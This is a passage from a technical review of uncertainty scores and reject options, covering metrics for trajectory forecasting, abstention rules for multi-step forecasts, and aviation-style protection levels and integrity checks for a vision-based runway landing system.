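The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between the forecast and true positions over all time steps, and the final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last step. For the braking car, with one position per second, the distances are 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 metres, so the ADE is 11 metres and the FDE is 25 metres.

When a forecast contains several paths, the measure has to combine their errors. Malinin, Gal and colleagues (2021), in *Shifts*, define the common versions:

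- **minADE and minFDE:** the error of the path closest to the true one
- **top-1 ADE:** the error of the path with the highest probability
- **weighted ADE:** the average error of all the paths, weighted by their probabilities

A planner can't choose the path with the lowest error, because the errors can't be measured until later. Neither minADE nor the 2-metre miss rule takes the paths' probabilities into account, and adding more paths makes a good score easier to get. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) samples 80 paths per forecast for these measures. If each path had an independent 5% chance of ending within 2 metres of the truth, a single path would miss 95% of the time, but all 80 would miss 1.7% of the time.

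Averages over many forecasts also hide rare large errors. *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections using time-to-collision and crossing-zone context* (2026) therefore reports how many forecasts exceed an error tolerance and how large the errors are in those that do. According to *Measuring What Matters* (2025), simple displacement errors often suffice in scenes with little interaction, such as highways.

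### Two good paths and a bad average

Suppose a car approaches a T-junction and is equally likely to turn left or right. After one second it will be 6 metres ahead. After two seconds it will be 10 metres ahead and 4 metres to one side, and after three seconds 12 metres ahead and 12 metres to one side. The average of the two paths goes straight on and ends in the middle of the road the car is joining, where hardly any driver would stop.

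The table compares three forecasts, averaged over both possible turns. The last two columns weight each path by its probability.

| Forecast | minADE (m) | Weighted ADE (m) | Squared error (m²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left and right, 50% each | 0 | 5.3 | 107 |
| Left only | 5.3 | 5.3 | 107 |
| Straight on | 5.3 | 5.3 | 53 |

Squared error favours the path that nobody will take, and weighted ADE can't tell the three forecasts apart. Only minADE prefers the correct one.

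Malinin and colleagues argue that weighted ADE favours a forecast of going straight on at a T-junction. In their numerical example, the outcomes are near +10 and −10, and the middle forecast gets an error of 101.5, compared with 201.5 for the correct pair. These figures are squared distances. With the plain distances used in their definition of ADE, the errors would be about 10.0 and 10.4, so the middle forecast would have only a small advantage.

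When one turn is more likely, weighted ADE has a different flaw, which is that an overconfident forecast can score better than a correct one. If the car turns left 70% of the time, a forecast with the correct probabilities has an expected weighted ADE of 4.5 metres, while a forecast that gives the left turn 100% has 3.2 metres. Malinin and colleagues instead propose a likelihood measure that places a normal distribution around each path. In their example, this measure is about 1 for the correct pair and about 50 for the middle forecast.

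At the same junction, the variance of the car's sideways position after three seconds is 144 square metres, so a variance threshold would reject this forecast among the first. But the forecast is as good as it can be, because the driver's choice is not yet visible. It is also useful, since a planner can keep both exits clear until the car starts to turn. A wide spread of paths is a reason to reject only if the planner can't handle all of them.

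### Earlier results: the Shifts benchmark

Malinin and colleagues built the Shifts benchmark in 2021 to test predictions and error scores together. Its driving part contains 600,000 scenes from six cities and towns, each with five seconds of past motion and five seconds to forecast. The training data come from Moscow in dry weather, while part of the test data come from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor and include rain, sleet and snow. For each vehicle, a forecaster outputs up to five paths, each with a probability, and one error score.

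The benchmark uses error-retention curves. Researchers take the predictions that have the highest error scores and substitute the true values, as if a perfect expert had answered. They then plot the average error over all inputs against the share of predictions kept. A risk–coverage curve instead averages over accepted predictions only. For the ten invented frames from the distance camera, withholding the two worst gives an average error of 0.81 metres on a risk–coverage curve and 0.65 metres on a retention curve, because the retention curve includes the two replaced frames with an error of zero.

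The area under the retention curve shrinks if the predictions get more accurate or if the score ranks them better. With a random ranking, the curve is a straight line and the area is half the average error.

Malinin and colleagues tested two kinds of forecaster as ensembles of five networks, with an error score based on the probabilities the networks assigned to the paths. A simple recurrent network had a weighted ADE of 1.08 metres and a retention area of 0.258, compared with 0.541 for a random ranking. The more flexible Deep Imitative Model had a lower minADE (0.77 against 0.82 metres), but its weighted ADE was 1.49 metres and its retention area 0.411. It was better at including a good path but worse at giving good paths high probabilities, so the ranking of the two forecasters depends on the measure.

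The recurrent ensemble's score ranked errors fairly well but barely separated unfamiliar scenes from familiar ones, with an AUROC of 52%. Malinin and colleagues suggest that all the scenes may contain a lot of irreducible uncertainty.

### Model uncertainty and motion uncertainty

The spread of forecast paths can come from the driver's options or from disagreement between networks. *Failure Detection for Motion Prediction of Autonomous Driving* (Shao, Xu and colleagues, 2023) calls the first motion uncertainty and the second model uncertainty, and compares them as error scores. If five networks all give left and right equal chances, motion uncertainty is high and model uncertainty is low. If three networks are sure of left and two are sure of right, model uncertainty is high.

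Their main forecaster, GRIP+++, predicts whether a road user will go straight, turn left, turn right or stop, then predicts a path for that manoeuvre. They trained five copies on recordings from a junction with traffic lights and used them to forecast three seconds ahead. The table shows how much of the gap between random and perfect ranking each score closed. The table also includes two other forecasters, which they tested on the nuScenes driving data.

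| Forecaster | Error score | Error to rank | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRIP+++ | Spread between networks | ADE of the average path | 79% |
| GRIP+++ | Spread between manoeuvres | ADE of the average path | 68% |
| GRIP+++ | Doubt about the manoeuvre | ADE of the average path | 46% |
| Trajectron++ | Spread of sampled paths | mean ADE of the paths | 92% |
| Trajectron++ | Spread of sampled paths | minADE | 78% |
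| PGP | Spread of output paths | minADE | 27% |

Shao and colleagues conclude that model uncertainty is the better score, but their test favours it. They measured the GRIP+++ errors on paths for the manoeuvre the road user actually made, which excludes errors caused by predicting the wrong manoeuvre. They also calculated the spread between networks from paths for that manoeuvre, although a car would not know in time which one it was.

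The 92% for Trajectron++ is also easier to reach than it looks. The mean error of a set of paths is large whenever the paths are far apart, so their spread predicts that error almost by definition. The result for PGP may be weak because PGP samples many paths and groups them into clusters, so the spread of its final output partly reflects the clustering.

The ranking still worked at new junctions, even though the errors grew. When Shao and colleagues tested GRIP+++ without retraining at a junction in Bulgaria and one in the United States, the spread between networks still closed 73% and 71% of the gap. But the average ADE along the rejection curve rose from 0.14 metres at the original junction to 0.23 and 0.49 metres, so a score threshold set at the original junction would not keep the same selective risk at the new ones.

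A companion study, *How Does Traffic Environment Quantitatively Affect the Autonomous Driving Prediction?* (Shao, Xu and colleagues, 2023), found that the target vehicle's own motion had relatively strong effects on the forecast error and the disagreement between networks. This may explain why scores that use the forecast paths, which contain speed and acceleration, did better than scores based only on the choice of manoeuvre.

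### Learning to predict the path error

In *Joint Out-of-Distribution Detection and Uncertainty Estimation for Trajectory Prediction*, Wiederer, Schmidt and colleagues (2023) trained an error predictor for the Shifts data. They first trained a forecaster with five output paths and froze it, then trained a small network to predict the logarithm of the weighted ADE from the forecaster's 128 internal features for each vehicle. A separate density model of those features flagged unfamiliar scenes. The small network and the density model together added 0.14 milliseconds, or about 5%, to the computing time.

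The forecaster's weighted ADE was 1.07 metres. The next table compares several error scores for it.

| Error score | Retention area | Gap closed | AUROC for unfamiliar scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.536 | 0% | 50% |
| Average confidence in the paths | 0.440 | 28% | 54.6% |
| Density of internal features | 0.440 | 28% | 56.8% |
| Spread of the forecast distribution | 0.244 | 84% | 50.3% |
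| Error network | 0.232 | 88% | 52.3% |
| Perfect ranking | 0.190 | 100% | – |

The error network was best at ranking errors and the density model was best at detecting unfamiliar scenes, but each was poor at the other task. The forecast's own spread, which needed no further training, did almost as well as the error network.

A forecast can have a high weighted ADE because it spreads probability over several paths. At the T-junction, the correct two-path forecast has a weighted ADE of 5.3 metres whichever way the car turns, so an ideal error network would predict a large error and reject the forecast. Training the network on minADE would avoid this, but the score would no longer reflect errors in the path probabilities.

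### Unfamiliar scenes and noisy inputs in 2026

More recent work has made the larger gains in detecting unfamiliar scenes. *Forecasting the Past* (De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis, 2026) reached an AUROC of 71.0% on Shifts, compared with 56.8% for the density model. The method freezes the forecaster's encoder and trains a new output network to predict the second half of a vehicle's past path from the first half. The car has already observed that second half, so it can compute the loss immediately. The score is the size of the loss gradient at the last layer. Using the loss itself as the score gave an AUROC of only 51%.

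They also removed left turns, right turns or fast vehicles from the Argoverse training data and tried to detect them in testing. The AUROC was 70% to 79%, but the unfamiliar scenes often had smaller gradients than the familiar ones, the reverse of the result on Shifts. Rejecting scenes with large gradients could therefore reject the wrong ones. De Vita and colleagues think the training had not converged.

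These figures do not measure how well the gradient ranks forecast errors, because an unfamiliar scene can be easy to forecast and a familiar one hard. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) instead uses the forecaster's displacement errors over time. The car can compute those errors only afterwards, so it can't use them to reject the same forecast.

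Forecasts can also be wrong because the observed past path contains errors. Da Silva Martins, Petrovic and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Forecasting from Imperfect Tracking*, give the forecaster a variance for each observed position. Part of this variance comes from uncertainty about which detection belongs to which pedestrian. If two detections 2 metres apart are equally likely to be the right person, this uncertainty adds 1 square metre to the variance. On recordings with real tracking errors, the method reduced displacement error and improved the balance between interval coverage and interval size. The input variances are rough because they come from the size of the detected box and the detector's confidence.

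### A cut-off time for each type of scene

Shu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees*, decide how much of a path to keep. They sort scenes from the nuPlan dataset into normal driving, lane changes, intersections and roundabouts, and treat each type separately. The forecasts cover eight seconds. The method has three steps:

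1. Use conformal prediction to set interval widths along and across the road for each future moment.
2. Fit a curve for each scene type that relates the interval width to the mean absolute error.
3. Convert the widths into a risk between 0 and 1, and cut the path where the risk passes 0.8.

The method builds intervals meant to contain the whole path, which is harder than containing each position separately. If ten 90% intervals missed independently, all ten would contain the truth about 35% of the time. Errors at neighbouring moments are related, so the method uses a copula, a statistical model of how the errors depend on each other.

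For a target of 80%, the intervals averaged 29 square metres in normal driving and 303 at intersections. The next table shows when the method cut the paths.

| Scene type | Cut-off with 80% intervals | Cut-off with 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Normal driving | 3.9 s | 0.3 s |
| Roundabout | 2.5 s | 0.0 s |
| Intersection | 1.1 s | 0.5 s |
| Lane change | 0.8 s | 0.1 s |

The cut-off depends heavily on the chosen interval coverage. With 95% intervals, the system would withhold nearly everything, even in normal driving. Shu and colleagues prefer 80% intervals as a compromise between coverage and usable length.

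Within a scene type, every forecast gets the same interval widths and therefore the same cut-off. A car driving straight across an empty intersection and a car starting a left turn through traffic are both intersection scenes, so the method would keep 1.1 seconds of each forecast. The scene types are also rough, since the roundabout group consists of scenes in pick-up and drop-off areas. The error for each moment and direction comes from whichever predicted path was closest to the true one, so the intervals describe the error of a choice that a planner can't make in advance.

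### Withholding part of a forecast

Stradiotti, Devos and colleagues (2026) derived the best rules for withholding part of a forecast in *Bounded-Abstention Multi-horizon Time-series Forecasting*. Let ρₜ be the expected error at step t, which for squared error and a perfect predictor is the conditional variance. The answer rate is now the average share of steps for which the system gives a forecast, and the selective risk is the average error over those steps.

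If the system can accept or reject each step separately, the single-output rule applies to every step, which gives step t when ρₜ is below a limit γ. The result may have gaps, which makes it hard to see a trend. Stradiotti and colleagues therefore study three rules without gaps:

- **Full abstention** gives the whole forecast if the sum of ρₜ over all steps is below a threshold, and otherwise gives nothing.
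- **Partial abstention** gives steps 1 to e, choosing the e with the lowest sum of (ρₜ − γ).
- **Interval abstention** gives steps s to e, choosing both ends to make the same sum as low as possible.

Outputting no steps counts as a sum of zero. The limit γ acts as a reward for each step the system outputs. The system sets γ using other time series, without their future values, so that the average share of steps it outputs reaches the target.

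Suppose a forecast has six steps with expected errors of 5, 1, 2, 5, 1 and 12, and the reward is 4 per step. The threshold for full abstention is then 6 × 4 = 24.

| Rule | Steps given | Sum of (ρₜ − 4) | Average error of given steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each step separately | 2, 3, 5 | −8 | 1.3 |
| Interval abstention | 2 to 5 | −7 | 2.3 |
| Partial abstention | 1 to 5 | −6 | 2.8 |
| Full abstention | none | 0 | – |

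Interval abstention includes step 4, although that step's error of 5 is above the limit, because doing so lets it include step 5. Stradiotti and colleagues' description of γ as a limit on each additional step's error holds only when the expected error rises steadily.

For the car at the T-junction, the variances at one, two and three seconds are 0, 16 and 144 square metres. With γ = 10, partial abstention outputs only the position at one second, before the two paths separate. Partial abstention suits driving because a planner needs the nearest positions first. Interval abstention suits cases such as traffic after a crash, where the delay an hour from now may be easier to predict than the delay ten minutes from now.

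All these rules add up errors, so they don't require modeling how errors at different steps depend on each other. If a path instead fails when the error at any position exceeds a tolerance, that dependence matters, as it did for intervals around a whole path.

Stradiotti and colleagues tested the rules on 24 datasets with horizons of 6 to 50 steps, at answer rates from 70% to 95%. They used a small recurrent network with a variance head, trained with β-NLL. Full abstention had a lower selective risk than three other methods on 22 of the datasets. Its risk averaged 14% lower than that of two methods based on interval width, and 19% lower than that of dropout. Each of the other methods had its own separately trained forecaster, so some of this gain may come from better forecasts rather than better rejection.

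The three rules share a forecaster, which makes comparing them cleaner. Partial abstention lowered the selective risk by 7% compared with full abstention, and interval abstention lowered it by another 2%. The second gain was small because errors usually grow with time, so the best stretch usually starts at step 1. On two datasets, however, it started later for nearly 40% of the test series. Cutting every series at the same step was the worst method, which suggests that a fixed cut-off for each scene type could also be improved.

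### Forecasts that don't fit together

Some forecasts contain several variables, such as electricity demand in many places. Each one can look plausible while the combination does not. Xie and Alsinglawi (2026), in *Structure-Aware Graph Abstention for Reliable Selective Forecasting*, use this as an error score. Their model learns a graph, which is a table of weights Aᵢⱼ for how closely variables i and j move together. With D variables, the score is

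(1/D²) × Σ Aᵢⱼ × (sum over time of the squared gap between forecasts i and j).

Suppose demand in two neighbouring towns normally rises together, and both weights between them are 1. If the forecast is 1, 2, 3 for one town and 1, 1, 1 for the other, the squared gaps add up to 5 and the score is (5 + 5) ÷ 4 = 2.5. If both forecasts rise together as 1, 2, 3, the score is 0. The graph has no time delays, and without negative weights it can't represent a variable that normally falls when another rises.

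Training includes a penalty that makes the score correlate with the forecast errors. The score is therefore partly an error predictor and has the usual weakness of learning from training errors.

Xie and Alsinglawi compared the graph score with an energy score, which measures how plausible the whole forecast is, using seven datasets and four forecasting models. The results varied widely. At a 50% answer rate on one set of electricity transformer data, the graph score's selective risk was 25% lower than the energy score's for the PatchTST model but 33% higher for TimesNet. TimesNet's error with the graph score was also 26% higher than with no rejection. The gains were largest on the weather, electricity and traffic data, where the variables are more closely linked.

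The energy score was sometimes a weak baseline. For PatchTST on another set of transformer data, withholding half of the forecasts based on this score raised the mean squared error of the rest from 0.360 to 0.400. Xie and Alsinglawi also set the thresholds for these comparisons on the test data, which guarantees the intended answer rate. When they used separate validation data instead, as a real system must, no test forecasts met the threshold in some settings.

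## Error bounds and alert limits in aircraft landing

Most of the systems covered so far get their rejection threshold from a rejection budget or from errors on held-out data. In aviation, regulators instead fix the largest position error that an aircraft can tolerate in each phase of flight, and a navigation system may guide the aircraft only while it can bound its error below that limit. Engineers built this reject option for satellite navigation, and researchers at Stanford and Airbus have now adapted it to neural networks that help estimate an aircraft's position from images of the runway.

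### The tolerable error and the bound on the current error

The alert limit is aviation's version of a tolerance, and it shrinks as the aircraft gets closer to the ground. *The SBAS Integrity Concept Standardised by ICAO* (Roturier, Chatre and Ventura-Traveset, 2006) lists the alert limits that the International Civil Aviation Organization sets for satellite navigation, some of which are in the table.

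| Operation | Horizontal limit | Vertical limit | Time allowed to warn the crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruising flight, loosest limit | 7.4 km | none | 5 minutes |
| Approach without vertical guidance | 556 m | none | 10 seconds |
| Approach with vertical guidance, type I | 40 m | 50 m | 10 seconds |
| Category I precision approach | 40 m | 10–15 m | 6 seconds |

The true error is unknown in flight, so the system computes a protection level, a bound that the error exceeds only with a tiny, prescribed probability. The system is available when the protection level is within the alert limit. Otherwise, the crew must use another instrument. In terms of selective regression, the protection level acts as the error score, the alert limit as the threshold, and availability, the share of time the system is usable, as the answer rate.

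With a vertical limit of 15 metres, there are four possible outcomes:

| Protection level | True error | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m | 3 m | The crew uses a good position |
| 8 m | 18 m | The crew uses a dangerous position |
| 22 m | 3 m | The system withholds a good position |
| 22 m | 18 m | The system withholds a dangerous position |

In aviation, the second outcome is called hazardously misleading information. If the protection level is 8 metres and the error is 11, the bound has failed but the error is still within the alert limit. *Integrity* (2011), an entry in Navipedia, the European Space Agency's encyclopedia of satellite navigation, calls this case misleading information.

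The integrity risk is the probability that the error exceeds the alert limit without a warning. For a Category I approach, the allowed risk is 2 in 10 million. This is the fraction of all predictions, including rejected ones, that the system accepts and that fail. A system that never gives a position therefore has no integrity risk, so aviation also has to set requirements for availability.

Nobody could prove such a rate by counting failures, because the earlier rule of 3 ÷ n would require 15 million independent approaches without one. Engineers therefore calculate the bound from a model of the errors. If the vertical error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.5 metres, the protection level is 5.33 × 1.5 = 8 metres, because a normal error exceeds 5.33 standard deviations once in 10 million times.

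The bound depends on the model being right that far out. Roturier and colleagues report that the expert panel behind the standard found no general method to guarantee this and left each system's designers to show that their variances were large enough.

Tests can also make a system look safer than it is. Tossaint, Samson and colleagues (2006), in *The Stanford – ESA Integrity Diagram*, plotted true errors against protection levels for an early test version of Europe's satellite correction service. On one day in the Canary Islands, the usual plot showed no misleading information because accurate satellites masked the faulty ones. When the team recomputed the position from every possible subset of the visible satellites, a huge number of subsets gave errors above their protection levels.

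### From runway corners to a position

Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, use a network to find the four corners of the runway in an image, and leave the rest to geometry:

1. Crop the image to 224 by 224 pixels around the runway.
2. Compute a heat map for each corner. The predicted corner is the average of all grid positions, weighted by the heat map, so it can fall between two pixels.
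3. Predict a horizontal and a vertical standard deviation for each corner. This is a variance head, trained with the Gaussian loss.
4. Search for the position and orientation from which a camera would see the runway's surveyed corners where the network placed them. Corners with a larger standard deviation count for less.

In the experiments, the crop always contained the runway, but a working system would need a detector to find it. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) applies conformal prediction to that detection step. The method gives boxes in the image but doesn't bound the aircraft's position in metres.

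Pixel errors turn into very different position errors depending on the direction. Take a camera with a focal length of 7,350 pixels, 1 kilometre from a runway 50 metres wide. Moving 1 metre sideways shifts the near corners by 7.4 pixels. Moving 1 metre forward widens the near end of the runway, about 370 pixels across, by only 0.37 pixels. An error of 1 pixel is therefore worth about 14 centimetres sideways but almost 3 metres in distance. The general formula is

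pose covariance = (Hᵀ Σ⁻¹ H)⁻¹,

where H lists how far each corner moves in the image for a small change in each unknown, and Σ contains the predicted pixel variances.

*Probabilistic Parameter Estimators and Calibration Metrics for Pose Estimation from Image Features* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2024) compared this formula with two slower methods based on random sampling. With normally distributed pixel errors, all three gave well-calibrated positions, and the formula took 0.4 milliseconds compared with 50 to 300 for the others. All three were overconfident when errors were correlated between corners, as they sometimes are in real measurements, and the model did not account for this. The formula was also poorly calibrated when a quarter of the errors came from a distribution three times as wide as the rest.

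Such errors are especially bad for a protection level. For a single measurement with this mixture, even if an engineer knew the exact variance and set the bound at 5.33 standard deviations, the error would exceed the bound about once in 1,900 times instead of once in 10 million.

### Checking the measurements against each other

A variance head can predict a small error when the actual error is large, so the 2025 system adds a check from satellite navigation called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). RAIM needs more measurements than unknowns. A satellite receiver solves for four unknowns, its three position coordinates and its clock error, so four satellites are enough to find its position. With a fifth it can detect a fault, and with a sixth it can identify the faulty satellite.

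In the simplest case, two sensors measure the same distance, each with a standard deviation of 1 metre. If they read 40 and 46 metres, the best estimate is 43, and each reading differs from it by 3. Dividing each squared difference by the sensor's variance and adding the results gives 9 + 9 = 18. When both sensors work, this sum follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, because there is one spare measurement, and it exceeds 19.5 once in 100,000 times. With the alarm set at that level, these readings pass, although they differ by 6 metres. Readings of 40 and 47 would give 24.5 and set off the alarm.

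Each of the runway's four corners gives a horizontal and a vertical pixel coordinate, for a total of eight measurements. Position and orientation have three unknowns each, which leaves 8 − 6 = 2 spare measurements. The sum of squared misses therefore has two degrees of freedom, and the probability that it exceeds t without a fault is e^(−t/2). For one false alarm in 100,000 images, t is 23.

The check detects only errors that no position and orientation would explain. If the network shifts all four corners 5 pixels to the right, a camera turned by 0.04° would produce almost the same image, so the solver attributes the shift to a turn and the misses stay near zero. Valentin and colleagues note that the check can't detect errors that are perfectly correlated between corners.

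### Results on runway images

Valentin and colleagues trained and tested the network on LARD, a public dataset of runway images with labelled corners. Their best network had an average error of 0.5 pixels, and their smallest network averaged 0.8. Networks with the same base but an ordinary output layer had errors of 1.5 to 10.6 pixels. These errors are measured in pixels of the cropped image, and the paper gives no position error in metres.

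The predicted standard deviations were typically about 1 pixel and slightly too small. Valentin and colleagues estimate that raising them by about 20% would calibrate them fully on the validation images. Even a 20% gap matters in the tails, because it makes the sum of squared misses 1.44 times too large and raises the false-alarm rate at a threshold of 23 from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 3,000.

The validation images were a random fifth of the data, which may also make the network look better than it is. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, split the same dataset by runway to avoid the kind of data leak that Lawal and colleagues found with flights of the same jet engine.

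To test the consistency check, Valentin and colleagues took a mistake the network had made, placing the far end of the runway 184 metres too close, and simulated it on every validation image. The sums of squared misses for these images were clearly separated from the normal sums, which closely followed the chi-squared distribution. They tested only this one large fault, and the paper gives no detection rates for smaller ones. The printed algorithm also has its last step reversed, so it rejects the consistent images.

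### A bound that allows for undetected faults

Passing the check does not prove that a position is safe. Readings of 40 and 46 metres from the two sensors pass, but if the true distance is 40 metres, the estimate of 43 is 3 metres off. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, 2026) derives a bound that also covers faults the check misses.

A fault that exactly mimics a change of position cannot be detected, so no finite bound could cover every possible fault. The method therefore uses a list of fault hypotheses, such as "the third corner is wrong by any amount, and the others have only normal noise". For each hypothesis, it calculates how far the worst undetected fault could move the estimate.

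The two sensors show the steps. Bruvik and colleagues allow a total risk of 1 in 100,000 and assume that each measurement source fails once in 10,000 times. The same figures give:

1. **Split the risk.** Half of it, 5 in a million, goes to errors from ordinary noise, and half to undetected faults.
2. **Find the allowed miss rate.** One of the two sensors fails in 2 of 10,000 cases, so the check may miss 5 in a million ÷ 2 in 10,000 = 2.5% of faults.
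3. **Find the largest fault that is missed that often.** The alarm level of 19.5 is a combined miss of 4.42. Noise changes the combined miss by about 1, so a fault that pushes it to 4.42 + 1.96 = 6.38 slips through 2.5% of the time.
4. **Convert it to metres.** If one sensor is off by b, the estimate moves by b/2 and the combined miss by b/√2. The ratio, called the slope, is 0.71, so the fault moves the estimate by up to 0.71 × 6.38 = 4.5 metres.
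5. **Add the noise.** The estimate has a standard deviation of 0.71 metres, and the noise's share of the risk requires 4.56 of them, or 3.2 metres.

The protection level is 4.5 + 3.2 = 7.7 metres. A larger fault would move the estimate further, but the check would miss it less often than the budget allows. In general,

protection level = (largest slope over all hypotheses) × λ + k × σ,

where λ is the 6.38 from step 3, k is the 4.56 from step 5, and σ is the standard deviation of the estimate. For the four runway corners, the allowed miss rate is 1.25% and λ is about 7.

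The bound depends on the geometry, the expected noise and the risk budget. In the landing system, the network predicts the noise from each image, so the bound changes from image to image. How well the two readings agree doesn't affect the bound, as long as they pass the check.

The assumed fault rate is the least supported number in the calculation. Satellite operators have records of past faults, but Bruvik and colleagues say that nothing comparable exists for networks that predict runway corners. In the two-sensor example, raising one sensor's fault rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 moves the bound only from 7.7 to 8.7 metres. Simultaneous faults are a bigger problem, because with four corners and six unknowns the method can cover only one faulty corner at a time. If corners fail independently with probability p, two or more fail in about 6p² of images. That is 6 in 100 million at the assumed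 rate, but if p were above about 1 in 5,500, simultaneous faults would use up the entire Category I risk of 2 in 10 million and no protection level could meet the requirement. Even 1,261 validation images with no faulty corners would only show that p is below about 1 in 1,700.

### Distance, keypoints and pixel noise

Bruvik and colleagues computed the bounds for a simulated runway 3 kilometres long and 50 metres wide, with independent errors of 1 pixel. The table gives the bound on distance along the approach, which was always the largest of the bounds.

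| Aircraft's distance | Points found in the image | Bound on distance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 km | 4 corners | over 700 m |
| 2 km | 4 corners, orientation known from other instruments | under 140 m |
| 1 km | 4 corners | over 400 m |
| 1 km | 20 points | about 32 m |
| 1 km | 30 points | under 26 m |

With four corners, the bounds on sideways position and height were 24 to 52 metres. The height bound is too loose for a Category I approach, which allows at most 15 metres. With the orientation known, the bounds at 2 kilometres fell to about 2.5 metres sideways and 6 metres in height, which would meet the Category I limits. But the simulation allowed 50 times the risk permitted for an approach, which is 2 in 10 million. It also treated the orientation as exact, although an error of 0.1° would shift every corner by about 13 pixels with this camera.

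Extra points average out noise and make a single faulty point easier to detect. With many points, the bound shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of their number, so halving it takes four times as many. Five or more points also make it possible to cover two simultaneous faults. The simulated errors were independent, but the errors of neighbouring points along a runway edge are probably correlated. If the errors have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.7, increasing the number of points from 4 to 30 reduces the variance of the average error only from 0.78 to 0.71.

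The bound is proportional to the network's pixel noise, which has to be measured in pixels of the full image. At 1 kilometre, the simulated runway is about 830 pixels tall, and the 2025 method would shrink the image fourfold to fit the runway into the crop. A standard deviation of 1 pixel in the crop would then be 4 pixels in the full image, and all the bounds would be four times as large.

### Compared with thresholding the network's variance

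When the network places the far end of the runway 184 metres too close and predicts a small variance, a variance threshold accepts the result but the consistency check rejects it. The check can catch errors that the predicted variance doesn't reflect, as long as they conflict with the shape of the runway. It still depends on the variances, which determine how large an error it treats as normal. Variances that are too small cause false alarms and make the error bounds too tight, while variances that are too large hide faults and make the system unavailable.

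In the same example, a misplaced far end moves two corners at once, but with four corners the protection level covers an error in only one. The check happened to catch this fault, but if a subtler version had passed, the bound would not have accounted for it. The fault also breaks the assumption that corners fail independently, because one misread marking can displace both.

Fog or a dirty lens could disturb every corner at once. Dario and colleagues suggest adding monitors that don't rely on geometry. One checks whether the aircraft is inside the approach zone the system was designed for. Another compares image properties, such as brightness and the amount of visible edges, with those of the training images. A third compares the network's internal features with those from correct detections. These monitors might catch some shared faults, but they don't provide an error bound in metres.

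Estimating the fault rates and the size of normal errors would require data that barely exist. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PASS*, point out that public runway datasets mostly consist of separate images with labelled corners, and lack continuous flights, exact aircraft positions and controlled faults. Their simulator supplies all three, but it can't show how often a network fails on real approaches.

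### Applying the method to a single distance

A network that outputs one distance to the car ahead provides one measurement of one unknown. With no redundant measurement, the estimate always fits the measurement perfectly, and the protection level is infinite under the hypothesis that the network is wrong. A variance head doesn't help, because it predicts the size of the error without providing a second measurement of the distance. Dario and colleagues make the related point that, in vision generally, monitors that rely on redundant observations are hard to build where no alternative to the neural network exists.

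The method assumes that at most a few measurements fail at once, but several networks running on the same image can violate this assumption. The depth models that Jiang and colleagues tested often shared errors, so the consistency check could pass while the estimate was still wrong.

A depth map's scale can be checked if something in the scene has a known size. If a camera sits 1.5 metres above a flat road and the depth map puts the road 1.86 metres below it, the map's scale is 24% too large. This check could expose many of the scale errors that caused most failures in those tests. But it would not show whether the estimated distance to the car ahead is accurate, because a depth model can be far less accurate on objects than on the road, as Carnot and colleagues found.

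A radar gives the car a real second measurement. If the camera and the radar each have a standard deviation of 1 metre, as in the two-sensor example, the protection level is 7.7 metres. The braking car's buffer is only 4.7 metres, so the system would never be available. A third independent sensor with the same precision would lower the protection level to about 5.4 metres, which is still larger than the buffer. With two sensors, each would need a standard deviation of about 0.6 metres to fit within the buffer. That is 1.3% of the 48 metres at which the car has to brake, close to the smallest scale errors that Yang and colleagues measured.
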